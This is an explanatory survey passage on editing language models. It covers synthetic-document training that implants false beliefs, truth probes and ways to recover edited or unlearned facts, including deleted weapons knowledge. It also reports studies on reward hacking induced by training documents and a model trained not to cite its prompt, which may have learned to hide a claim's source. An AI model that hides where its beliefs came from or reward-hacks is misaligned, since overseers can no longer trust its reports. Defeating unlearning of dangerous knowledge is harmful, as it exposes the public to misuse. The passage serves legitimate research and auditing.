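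In one example from He and colleagues, an edit was supposed to make the model say that the star Tau Herculis is in the constellation "Hornax". While thinking, the model concluded that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules and gave its old answer, "Hercules". Another edit replaced the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, with Dagobert. The model began with "Dagobert", rejected it and settled on Clovis I. He and colleagues describe this as outdated knowledge coming back, but in the myth the father is Oedipus. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, so the edit seems to have moved the model toward Frankish history without leaving it with either the old belief or the new one.

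*Beyond Memorization* (2025) describes a failure more like the one with Hercules. An edit for a medical question supplied only the new answer, "Gold", which left the model's reasoning unchanged, and that reasoning led back to "Amalgam". Including an explanation in the edit worked better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that AlphaEdit's changes rarely carried over to related tasks, but they varied the amount of thinking only for models edited by synthetic document finetuning. In October 2026, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* still rated locate-then-edit methods as unsatisfactory on tasks that involve reasoning, despite several attempts to improve them.

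Many published success rates would not reveal such failures. Researchers often score an edit by giving the model the correct answer token by token and checking whether it predicts each next token, so the model cannot think before answering. *CRANE* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, criticises this practice and has another model read the whole chain of reasoning. Reading the thinking matters even when the final answer is right, because a model may repeat the new claim while treating it as something the user wants to hear. Gao and colleagues found this in some of their training examples when they stated a new fact without a background story. The model wrote that the fact conflicted with what it knew about the world and that it had to go along with the user.

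## A false baking temperature taught through synthetic documents

Locate-then-edit methods attach a new answer to a name, and the model often drops that answer when it reasons before responding. Synthetic document finetuning instead trains the model further on thousands of generated texts that presuppose the new claim. Training changes whichever weights help to predict those texts, so the engineer doesn't have to locate them. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in April 2025 and reported that it could insert all but the most implausible beliefs.

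Six months later, Slocum and colleagues tested how deep such beliefs go. One of the false claims they used was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C). The usual temperature is 350°F (177°C), which must appear in a great many recipes in a language model's training data.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The first step is to write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The researchers call this a universe context, and it includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. One training text for the cake claim, for example, says that the high heat gives a dark crust and a quick, even rise.

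The description also settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether the length of the year would change if gravity followed an inverse cube law, or whether something would keep it the same.

In the second step, another language model turns the description into documents. It lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates specific ideas for each type, writes the texts, then criticises and revises them. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

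The last step is training. As in its original training, the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, which means reducing

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens *x* of a document. To reduce L, the model has to make "450" more probable wherever a text leads up to a baking temperature, whether that text is a recipe or a safety manual. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document, left the marker's own tokens out of the sum, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the implanted topic in unrelated conversations. The changes went into an adapter.

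Belief rose when the documents agreed with the universe context and stated the claim clearly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the claim was attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Belief usually began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

### Four classes of claim and three methods

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible each would seem to the model beforehand.

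| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
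| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared document training with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which protects chosen old facts while adding new ones. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Because AlphaEdit works on short statements, they split each universe context into single sentences, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", with the ending changed from "350F" to "450F".

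The tests measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. A deep belief should turn up in related tasks, survive criticism and look like genuine knowledge in the model's internal vectors. In the tests of behaviour, another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Leaving out unclear answers, the score was

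belief rate = answers that fit the false claim / (answers that fit the false claim + answers that fit the true one)

### Planning a bakery's budget

A model that believes the cake claim should use it without a reminder. Some tests of this were practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Others were questions about consequences, such as safety rules for heat in commercial bakeries. The most indirect tests were Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from several guessed quantities. To estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, for example, the model has to consider how long an oven lasts, which depends on how hot it runs.

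Prompting and document training both changed answers to such questions, while AlphaEdit largely failed to. Training on the claim about gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another false claim was that traders unconsciously set prices by the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the document-trained model recommended them and cited the invented research from its training. The model edited with AlphaEdit weighed both options without mentioning the claim. Document training in English also changed answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

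The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which wasn't designed for claims that take several paragraphs to state. A sentence about a referendum needs enough context to make sense on its own, but that context also makes the key that AlphaEdit edits less distinct. Giving AlphaEdit many more versions of each sentence didn't consistently help.

The difference may arise because AlphaEdit ties "450" to a key the model forms when it reads about cake baking, and the model may never form a similar key while planning a budget. Varied documents require the model to predict the same claim from many different internal states, so it might use the claim when answering more kinds of question. One experiment gives this some support. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them, and at one extreme all the texts were paraphrases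 of the universe context. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect ones.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents make the model integrate the claim with its wider knowledge. But the experiment doesn't show what changed inside the model. It may have learned many separate associations, such as one for oven settings and another for safety manuals, so that more varied documents covered more of the test questions. Or training may have changed something all these answers depend on, from which the model regenerates its answer about the maintenance budget. Karmim and colleagues' small models learned consequences only one by one, which fits the first possibility. Researchers could test which is right by removing every mention of oven wear from the documents and then asking the model about the maintenance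 budget.

Even broad training may have less effect on questions far from its topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting political shift was smaller on more distant questions, though it still influenced a separate task on gender bias.

### Criticism, debate and longer thinking

Prompting did about as well as document training until the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell slightly in the document-trained models and substantially in the prompted ones. In other tests, the researchers asked the models to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, or to defend the claim against another model over four turns. Again, only the document-trained models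 mostly kept believing the claim.

In August 2022, 59 percent of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. One implanted claim was that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. When told to answer from first principles, the document-trained model still answered that it had passed, while the other two models gave the true result. In the debate, the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic", while the document-trained model kept defending its version. However, the opponent's arguments in this example were weak. Its main objection was that such a narrow win could not have had such quick legal effects.

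Belief in the implanted claims did fall substantially when the models saw stronger evidence, a simulated web search that returned a detailed description of the true situation. But for most classes of claim, a search that returned the false description moved the original model towards the false claim about as much. The fall therefore seems to reflect how readily models follow what they read in a prompt, and is weak evidence of how deeply they held the belief. It is still a practical problem for an engineer who implants a belief in a model that can search the web.

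To test whether longer thinking weakens implanted beliefs, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, two from each class except the one covering events after the training data ends. They varied the number of thinking steps from 0 to 30, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, or set an exact number of thinking tokens. They also told the model to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. None of this consistently reduced belief in the claims. In one answer about cakes, the model thought for nearly 1,000 tokens, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

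For every claim tested, the model switched sides while thinking in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the false claim on plausible ones. The researchers limited thinking to 1,200 tokens because the model began repeating itself beyond that. They also suggest that training may not have taught current models to question their own beliefs, which could change. By contrast, in tests on different facts, Gao and colleagues' locate-then-edit changes to the same model mostly disappeared when it thought.

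### How a truth probe works

A model could learn to act on a claim while still representing it internally as false. A linear truth probe is a simple way to look for this. Researchers collect the model's internal vector *h* for many statements they know to be true or false, and fit one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant *b*. The probe then gives the probability that a new statement is true:

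p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If *w* · *h* + *b* is positive, the probe classifies the statement as true. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of vectors, and the probe measures how far a statement's vector lies along it without changing the model.

Slocum and colleagues built the standard probes using vectors from layer 35 of each edited model and 200 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then applied the probes to questions about the implanted claims. An edit succeeded on a question only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the original answer as false. On this measure, both prompting and document training had high success rates for all but the most egregious claims.

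Slocum and colleagues take such errors as a sign that the model genuinely believes an implanted claim. That interpretation is hard to accept when the claim was implanted by prompting, because prompted models gave up the same claims when challenged. A standard probe seems to detect whether the model is currently treating a statement as true, and the model may be doing so only because it was prompted to.

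### Why a stricter probe finds a difference

The adversarial probes addressed the narrower question of whether any single direction separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining one. A probe therefore couldn't be fitted to its test topic, but it could pick up what the other implanted falsehoods had in common. They included implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

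These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. With document training, however, they missed every event after the end of the training data and three of the five events before it, failing to distinguish those claims from genuine knowledge.

A small example shows how the two kinds of probe can disagree about the same claim. Suppose each statement's vector has only two numbers.

| Statement | Vector | Standard probe, weights (1, 0) | Adversarial probe, weights (1, −2) |
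|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

Only the first number varies among ordinary statements, so the standard probe does not learn to use the second. The adversarial probe is trained on other implanted falsehoods and learns to identify them by the second number.

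The second number doesn't necessarily mean "false", though. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text is. Their synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe may therefore have detected that the model learned a claim from texts that presented it as surprising, which is different from the model disbelieving it. Passing the stricter test doesn't prove belief either, since there could be a difference that no single direction captures.

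### Gravity as an inverse cube law

Document training works less well the more a claim contradicts what the model has already learned. A model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. By the working definition this is not a belief, because the model doesn't treat the claim as true across different questions. Belief in the egregious claims was also low when the researchers gave models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was real.

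The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in two-option questions. It accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted success less well.

Training on more distinct documents helps instill belief in egregious claims. For one such claim, belief was 80 percent after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50 percent after training repeatedly on 2,000, with the same total amount of training. The more plausible claims didn't need as many distinct documents.

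These mixed results make it hard to give a yes-or-no answer about what a model believes. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, which replicates some of Anthropic's original results, argues that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, and that measuring these tendencies is the main difficulty. This description fits the gravity model well, but the cake model in the thinking test less well.

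### Believing the claim or playing along

A model that consistently answers "450°F" might have learned to play a character who believes it, or its answer might depend on the context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that training on synthetic documents doesn't rule out these possibilities, because researchers still have to find out what the model believes afterward, and they have only the methods they would use on any other model.

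Slocum and colleagues compared their document-trained models with the original model, which they instructed to pretend that a claim was true. The original model kept up the pretense well on direct questions, but much less well when also told to examine its own reasoning. In situations where a wrong answer would cause harm, it gave up subtle claims and false past events much more often than the document-trained models did.

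They also trained a model to pretend, using chats in which the system prompt labelled the claim as false and told the model to act as if it were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer gave the false claim. When they instead began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only the egregious beliefs weakened. The researchers think that training leaves a model's own beliefs unchanged if the model learns the false information as part of a separate role, and that a warning alone isn't enough.

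These experiments are good evidence that the model isn't keeping up a pretence it would drop as soon as someone challenged it. They can't rule out that it is playing a role it keeps up under every test. But a model that never left the role would treat 450°F as true in all its answers and reasoning, which is enough to meet the working definition. The model might still leave the role in some situation nobody has tested, so the objection about context still applies.

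Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of hidden disbelief inside smaller models. They used a method called a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a vector in a middle layer will affect the model's final vector and reads the result as words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in these readings while the model wrote its answer. In the original model, a false claim in the prompt raised this measure. In a document-trained model, the implanted claim did not raise it, but other false claims did. A model that was only pretending to believe the implanted claim would presumably react to it too, unless it had learned not to represent its doubts in words.

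### Side effects on other answers

Even when an implanted belief holds up, the training can change answers on other subjects. One model was trained on the claim that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had excellent trial results. When asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, it used the drug as an example. The marker and the ordinary web pages greatly reduced such intrusions, though the models still mentioned implanted topics somewhat more often than before.

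Without these precautions, models could sometimes name the implanted topic when asked what false information they had recently learned. They did so about as often when asked about true information. The topic had evidently become prominent, but the models may not have recognised the claim as false.

Document training can also blur the line between real and fictional things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models to complete "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and similar sentences, and recorded the probability of "real". They calculated

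separation = (average probability for 24 real things) − (average probability for 24 fictional things)

which is 1 for a model that distinguishes them perfectly and 0 for one that doesn't distinguish them at all. They report that models trained on documents about a single false claim lost this ability, while scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. A possible reason is that the documents present invented people and events as real, and the model learns this habit along with the claim. An engineer who checked only the usual benchmarks would miss the damage.

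### From cakes to claims about the model itself

Researchers usually want to change beliefs that matter more than a baking temperature. For example, they may want to see how a model would behave if it believed nobody was testing it, or to replace dangerous technical knowledge with plausible errors. Claims about a model's own character can also affect what it does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers. The texts contained no examples of this behaviour, but training on them could make it more or less common. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

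Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used the same approach before alignment training, the stage that teaches a model how to behave. They trained models on documents about the spec, the developer's written account of how the model should act. Two models that later had identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the spec in the documents. The method also substantially reduced harmful actions by models working autonomously. This work goes beyond that of Slocum and colleagues, who implanted isolated facts and left connected systems of beliefs and values for later research.

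### One model for thousands of claims

Large studies are expensive when every claim needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger therefore tried to train one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever claim appears between special tags in its prompt. During training, each document came after a tagged statement of the claim it supported. They then tested the model by putting new claims between the tags. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its thinking.

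On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. Adding more documents about the same claims helped much less. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, increasing the documents per claim from 1 to 500 raised the success rate from 21 to 32 percent. The model seems to learn a general habit of accepting tagged claims, and to learn it better from many different claims than from many documents about a few.

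The trained weights contain no association for a new claim such as the cake temperature. The model copies the claim from the prompt and treats it as its own knowledge. Without the tag, the model trained at the chosen settings believed such claims only as much as the original model did. Beliefs copied from the prompt were also weaker than those taught through a claim's own documents. The model abandoned them more often when a user pushed back, and when the claim concerned events after its training data, it more often cited the prompt as its source.

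Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised its scores, but may only have taught the model to hide where the claim came from. The tagged model kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones. In early trials, the researchers used tagged claims to influence whether a model thought it was being tested, but this didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

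## Edited and deleted facts that can be recovered, and what an audit can show

An edited model can pass most tests of a new belief while the old one remains somewhere in its weights. This may not matter much when an engineer is updating a fact about a football club, but it matters a great deal when the engineer is removing someone's private data or dangerous technical knowledge, because anyone who recovers the old answer has defeated the edit.

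Suppose an engineer has edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The association with Paris may have survived the edit, and the right intervention can recover it. Even if it is gone, the model or its user may be able to deduce the answer from other facts, such as that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris. Or the old belief may reappear only after someone trains the model a little further, perhaps for an unrelated purpose.

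### Reversing many edits at once

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite old facts or only suppress them. They edited false facts from CounterFact into three models and looked for a small set of weights in an edited layer that they could switch off to bring back the old answers. They chose a single set for all facts, using 3,000 ROME edits or 1,000 MEMIT edits, and tested it on held-out edits.

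Before this step, the edited models ranked the old answer above the new one for at most 7.2 percent of the facts. The table shows the results for the held-back edits after it.

| Method | Model | Share of the layer's weights switched off | Old answer preferred to new | Same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
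| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Holmov and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the signal that an edit adds. In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited with ROME contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the original one. Later attention layers then picked up this signal in place of the old fact, while the later MLP blocks worked much as before. When the researchers kept the chosen weights switched off during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. These results, like the earlier ones from Hase and colleagues, suggest that ROME and MEMIT mostly outweigh old facts.

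### Recovering old answers through the input

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing the weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a sequence of 16 vectors that goes in front of a question, then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. They did this for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, each edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three related methods.

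With the added vectors, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80.07 percent of the held-out facts on average, and for 72 to 86 percent depending on the model and editing method. Vectors trained on one editing method also worked on models edited with another, with match rates of 74 to 83 percent. A version made of ordinary text, which any user could type, reached 49.0 percent.

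Under ROME's formula, an input weakens an edit if it moves the key away from the edited one. In the example with two people, the edited weights are (−5, 5), and Merkel's key (1, 0) gives −5, which means "French". If added text moves her key to (0.1, 1), the value becomes 0.1 · (−5) + 1 · 5 = 4.5, and the model answers "German" again.

Measurements on the real models fit this account. The added vectors reduced the contribution of MEMIT's edits by 64 to 87 percent. But the reduction was about as large for facts that did not come back, so weakening the edit is not enough to restore the old answer.

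### How much could be guessing

In the example, "German" now comes entirely from the second number in the key, which Merkel may share with many other people. The model might give the same answer for any politician whose name follows the added text. So if an answer returns, that doesn't prove the model kept a trace of the particular fact. It may only be giving a typical answer to that kind of question.

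Testing on held-out facts rules out the simple explanation that the chosen weights or added vectors contain the answers themselves. Holmov and colleagues also tested ten kinds of relation they had not used to choose the weights. Their ROME reversal still made the model rank the old answer above the edited one for 77 percent of these facts in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama 3.2. But this measure compares only those two answers, so a procedure that destroyed the edit and left their order to chance would score about 50 percent, not far below the Llama result.

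Matching the old top prediction by luck is harder but still possible, because the 1,700 facts in the ROME test have only 204 different answers, spread over ten relations. Neither team reports how often guessing the most common answer for each relation would have produced a match. On the Wikipedia facts that Ravfogel and colleagues used, that strategy was right 14 to 18 percent of the time. If it did about as well here, guessing would explain only a small part of match rates between 60 and 86 percent.

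A prediction that matches the old one can still be wrong. In a separate test by Baser and colleagues, the three unedited models began their continuations with the correct answer only 21.1 percent of the time on average, so many of the matched predictions were probably wrong answers, or words such as "the". The 80.07 percent figure is best read as a measure of how far the old behaviour returns. The researchers caution that it doesn't show that the old knowledge is intact in any particular part of the network.

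Invented facts that nothing else implies would give a cleaner test here too. If a recovery method had no access to the original answers for the test facts, any success above the guessing rate would have to come from information still in the weights.

### Better recall in models nobody has edited

Baser and colleagues also placed their learned vectors in front of questions to the unedited models. Another language model judged 35.8 percent of the answers correct without the vectors and 55.1 percent with them. This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that models encode many facts that ordinary questions don't bring out.

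It also makes the recovery of edited facts harder to interpret, because an input that also helps with unedited facts does more than undo edits. Part of the improvement seems to come from the form of the answers. The share that began with the exact reference answer rose by about 30 percentage points, from 21.1 to 50.9 percent, while the share the judge accepted rose by only 19 points. The vectors apparently led the models to answer at once, which matters because the test stops after 32 tokens. By contrast, Holmov and colleagues' method usually lowered recall in unedited models, so it seems to act more specifically on edits.

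### Three facts about one family

A deleted fact can come back even if no trace of it remains. Researchers call the removal of chosen information from a trained model unlearning, and Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with three facts about a fictional family:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
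- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

Suppose an engineer deletes from a model the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. Anyone who gets the names of Wyatt's father and Camila's husband from the model can still conclude that Wyatt is her child, because they are the same man. To prevent this, the engineer also has to delete one of those two facts, but doesn't need to delete both.

Wu and colleagues define this goal precisely. Let K be the facts the model holds, U the facts it loses, and R a set of rules such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y". Write Ω(K \ U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts by these rules, including the facts themselves. The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if

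*k* ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

They score a deletion in two ways. Recall is the share of the deletions in a smallest sufficient set that the method made. If there are several such sets, they use the one that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model keeps. Suppose the model's facts also include that Sloane Lee was born in 1908 and worked as a banker, making five facts in total.

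| Facts deleted | Can one still deduce Camila's child? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| Child and father | No | 100% | 100% |
| Child, father and husband | No | 100% | 67% |

The researchers taught four models, the largest being Llama 3 8B, 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then tried to delete single facts with four common unlearning methods. The methods could remove the chosen fact itself without much damage, but they couldn't stop the model from deducing it from other facts without also deleting more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts. Larger models did better. For more than half of the facts, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of deletions that would prevent the deduction, so there is usually no single right choice of what to delete.

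The definition covers only conclusions that follow from the listed rules. The rule about husbands and fathers is only a good guess, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The rules also leave out some clues. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from *Harry Potter*, who must be siblings because both are children of Arthur and Molly. A model that forgot the parents could still guess from the shared surname that Ron and Ginny are related.

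It also matters who makes the deduction. Wu and colleagues are concerned about a person who asks for the two remaining facts and combines them, which the person can do even if the model can't. For an engineer who only wants to change what the model believes, the deduction matters only if the model makes it. The model is more likely to do so when it can write down the intermediate fact.

### Choosing what else to delete

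Wang and colleagues try to find the least harmful set of extra deletions. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, discards chains that don't support it, and estimates the model's confidence in each remaining fact. It then finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total confidence whose deletion breaks every chain. This assumes that deleting a fact does more harm when the model's confidence in it is higher.

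Suppose Wyatt has a sister, June, whose mother is Camila. There are now two chains to break:

| Chain | Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Through Xavier | Camila's husband is Xavier | 0.60 |
| Through Xavier | Wyatt's father is Xavier | 0.90 |
| Through June | Wyatt's sister is June | 0.70 |
| Through June | June's mother is Camila | 0.95 |

Deleting the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's sister has the lowest total penalty, 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30. Deleting all four facts would raise the penalty to 3.15 and protect the target no better.

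The researchers tested the method on relations between *Harry Potter* characters in two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They report that the models could still reliably infer the target facts when only those facts were deleted, and that cutting the chains produced deeper forgetting with less damage than removing every supporting fact. Because the method can cut only the chains it finds, Wang and colleagues also searched the models' internal vectors for people who had not appeared in the models' answers, and found many more chains.

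Deleting a fact means working backwards to whatever implies it, whereas changing one means working forward to its ripple effects.

### Deleted facts that return after more training

Further training can bring back deleted knowledge that ordinary questions no longer elicit. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a test of this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B from which researchers had removed knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. After modest retraining, accuracy on questions about the removed material rose by 27 percentage points for a model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method, and by 30 points for one treated with a variant called Adaptive-RMU.

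Some models regained very little knowledge because unlearning had hardly changed them, so there was little to regain. Others regained little because unlearning had damaged them so badly that their general behaviour had collapsed. A tester who looks only at how much knowledge returns could easily mistake one of these damaged models for a secure one.

Retraining can restore deleted facts even when the new training text doesn't contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on chemistry questions undid the removal of knowledge about business, and training on descriptions of *Harry Potter* characters brought back a deleted passage from one of the novels. The paper argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar subject. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few examples on the deleted topic restored the knowledge completely,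 while irrelevant examples did not. These results don't necessarily conflict, because text on other subjects varies in how closely its structure resembles that of the deleted text, and the unlearning methods also differed.

If a fact returns after the model is trained on text that neither contains nor implies it, then by the counting argument the fact must still have been in the weights. If the retraining text does contain the fact, the model may have learned it again. Researchers then need to test whether the model learns the fact faster than one that had never learned it.

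### Leaving the text out beforehand

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that after several common unlearning methods were used to delete invented biographies from Llama 2, the model quickly regained them when trained on them again. The paper's own method slowed this down, but a model trained without the biographies from the start learned them more slowly still. Leaving text out of training therefore seems safer than deleting what a model has learned from it, at least for facts that appear nowhere else.

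Real training data makes this much harder. A fact about a well-known person may appear in thousands of documents, in many forms, and a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Even if it removes every sentence that names Wyatt as Camila's child, sentences about her marriage and his father can still imply that he is. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models inferred links between the two ends of a path when no training text had stated those links.

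Filtering facts out of the training data removes the trace that recovery methods depend on, but a model may still be able to deduce those facts from others. Filtering also has to happen before training, when developers may not yet know what they will want to remove, and retraining a large model is usually too expensive. Even a perfect filter doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing text in a prompt or through further training.

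### What 300 questions can show

An auditor checking whether an edit has worked can test only a sample of the model's beliefs, because the number of derived beliefs is unlimited.

Suppose the auditor asks 300 questions about the tower and finds no answer that contradicts the edit. If a fraction θ of all such questions would produce a contradiction, the chance of finding none in *n* independent questions is

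P(no contradictions) = (1 − θ)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of θ for which this chance is exactly 5 percent. For 300 questions, it is

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, 300 clean answers in a row would be less than 5 percent likely. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of questions. A single contradiction among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

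A rate of 1 percent is not low for a widely used model. If users asked it 10,000 such questions a day, it could produce about 100 contradictions. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would require nearly 3,000 test questions without a contradiction.

The questions also have to be independent. Thirty questions in ten wordings each count as fewer than 300 independent questions, because a model that gets one wording right will probably get the others right too. If all ten wordings always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 9.5 percent. If the judge detects only 80 percent of contradictions, the bound for 300 independent questions rises from 1 to about 1.24 percent.

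Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of question the auditor sampled. On one of Gao and colleagues' sets of facts, most of ROME's edits seemed to work until the model could think before answering. An audit that never let the model think would have missed nearly all of these failures, however many questions it included. A random sample also doesn't protect against someone who searches for an input that brings back the old answer, as Baser and colleagues did.

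### What each check adds

Since each sample covers only one kind of question, an auditor needs several kinds of test. For the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they could include these:

| Check | Example | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "Which city would I visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" | The new answer depends on particular words | Whether the model uses the new claim in other tasks |
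| Reversed questions | "Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?" | The model can give the new fact in only one direction | Whether its consequences have changed |
| Implications | "Which river is closest to the tower?" | Other answers still fit the old belief | Consequences the auditor didn't think of |
| Thinking | Planning a day of sightseeing step by step | Related facts lead the model back to Paris | Whether other lines of reasoning would do the same |
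| Internal probes | Comparing the model's vectors for the claim with those for known truths | The model represents the claim differently from what it normally treats as true | Differences the probe can't pick up |
| Detection of edits | Looking for signs that an edit leaves inside the model | Somebody has probably changed this fact | Whether the new claim is false, and whether the old one survives |

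These checks show little unless they are also run on unedited facts. Even GPT-5 recalls fewer facts when a question is reversed, so a wrong answer to a reversed question about the tower may have nothing to do with the edit. A model can also fail a test of an implication because it never learned that implication, or because moving the tower to Rome doesn't determine the answer.

Detection is useful when the auditor doesn't know which facts have been changed. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguished edited from unedited facts using a model's internal representations, and suggest that this works because many edits rely on the same mechanism. They also found that ROME made GPT-2 XL unusually confident, with the edited model giving the new answers an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the old answers in the original model. But no fixed probability threshold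 would detect edits in every model, since the corresponding averages in Llama 3.2 were about 0.0002 and 0.00002.

Broader training may be harder to detect. Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to recognise implanted falsehoods, but the probes missed several of the more plausible ones. Even a perfect detector would flag legitimate corrections as well as malicious edits, so an auditor would still have to tell them apart.

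### Keeping a log of a model's beliefs

An auditor could try to read a model's beliefs from its internal state instead of questioning it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers build a "thought logging" system. It would take the full computational state of an AI system, along with relevant facts about its environment, and list its propositional attitudes over time. These are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a claim that can be true or false. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and an 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will achieve it.

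Chalmers acknowledges that a complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible, because a system that believes one claim arguably believes endlessly many others that follow from it. He suggests recording only the most significant attitudes, searching for those that meet some criterion, or limiting the log to currently active judgements, which in a neural network are those in its activations.

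A log of active judgements could be very useful for checking edits. If a model writes "Rome" while its internal state also contains the judgement that the tower is in Paris, the log would show both. But it would not show an old belief that the current question hasn't activated. Chalmers also describes "reason logging", which would record the earlier attitudes that led to each new one, so an auditor could see whether an answer was a derived belief and which other beliefs it depended on.

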